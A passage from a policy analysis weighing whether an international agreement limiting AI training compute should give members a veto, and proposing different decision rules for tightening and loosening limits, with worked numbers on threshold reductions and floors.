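The best argument for a veto is that some countries would not join without one. Under majority rule, a country that hosts a large share of the world's AI data centres would give other states power over one of its most valuable industries. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and so to want a way out. He also warns that a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Scher and colleagues expect the most powerful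 states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

A training ban without the United States or China would achieve little, so giving those two a veto might be worth its drawbacks. This fits Maggi and Morelli's expectation that the best rule may give a veto only to the strongest members.

A veto can also make decisions more legitimate, because every government that has to apply a new limit has accepted it. This argument supports a veto for all members much better than a veto for two. Under the MIRI draft, India or France might have to shut down a training project because of a change it had no vote on. Wasil and colleagues describe a compromise at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. An AI body could similarly give leading countries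 permanent seats without giving each a veto.

Finally, a veto protects against capture, in which a company or group of states gains control of the decisions. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for a higher limit, whether or not AI has become safer. An expert panel would be an obvious target. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so a panel that needed experts in the newest methods would probably have to recruit many of them from the industry it was limiting. A majority of governments could also tighten a limit to hold back a competitor. The MIRI draft requires consensus partly so that the agreement can withstand short-term pressure to weaken it.

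### The case against it

A veto can stop members from voting to weaken a limit, but that does not protect the limit in practice if it weakens by itself. With efficiency improving threefold each year, a government that wants a looser limit can get one by blocking the others from lowering it, without having to win a vote to raise it. The veto then mostly helps the members that want the limit to fail.

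Governments also cannot easily withdraw a veto from a partner that becomes hostile, as Russia did at Wassenaar. Relations between the United States and China could change as much during an AI agreement, which Scher and colleagues want to last for decades if necessary.

Limiting the veto to two countries makes agreement easier but does not guarantee it. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, two members will both accept it 90% of the time, while 30 members will all accept it only 21% of the time. But rivals do not decide independently. The United States and Russia also made decisions by consensus in the commission that oversaw New START, their last treaty on nuclear arms. According to Wasil and colleagues, the US government reported in January 2023 that Russia had not attended a session since October 2021, and the next month Russia suspended its participation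 in the treaty. Finke notes that the treaty has since expired. With only two members, the commission could not act without both.

### Different rules for tightening and loosening

Most of these problems become smaller if the body uses different rules for different decisions. It could require consensus, at least among the countries with the most computing power, to create a ban or raise a limit. Those are political choices, and if the members fail to agree, the existing protection remains. Lowering the limit to match measured gains in efficiency is closer to maintenance, and the body could leave that to experts unless a third of the members object. A common definition for reporting needs less protection, and letting members opt out of it would do little harm.

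Under this arrangement, country D would have to accept future reductions before it knew their size, so the treaty would have to limit what the experts could do. For example, it could let them lower the threshold once a year, by no more than the gain they had measured and never by more than a factor of three. If the research restrictions worked and efficiency improved by only 20% in a year, the experts could lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to no less than about 8.3 × 10²³. An emergency power like the one in the MIRI draft could deal with a sudden jump in efficiency, but the period would have to be longer than 30 days because governments would need time to check the evidence.

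D would probably also demand a floor below which the experts could not lower the limit. Without one, five reductions by a factor of three would lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹, which would affect many ordinary research projects. A floor of 10²³ would make the agreement much easier to sign. But if efficiency continued to improve at the old rate, the limit would reach that floor in just over two years, and any further reduction would again need D's consent.
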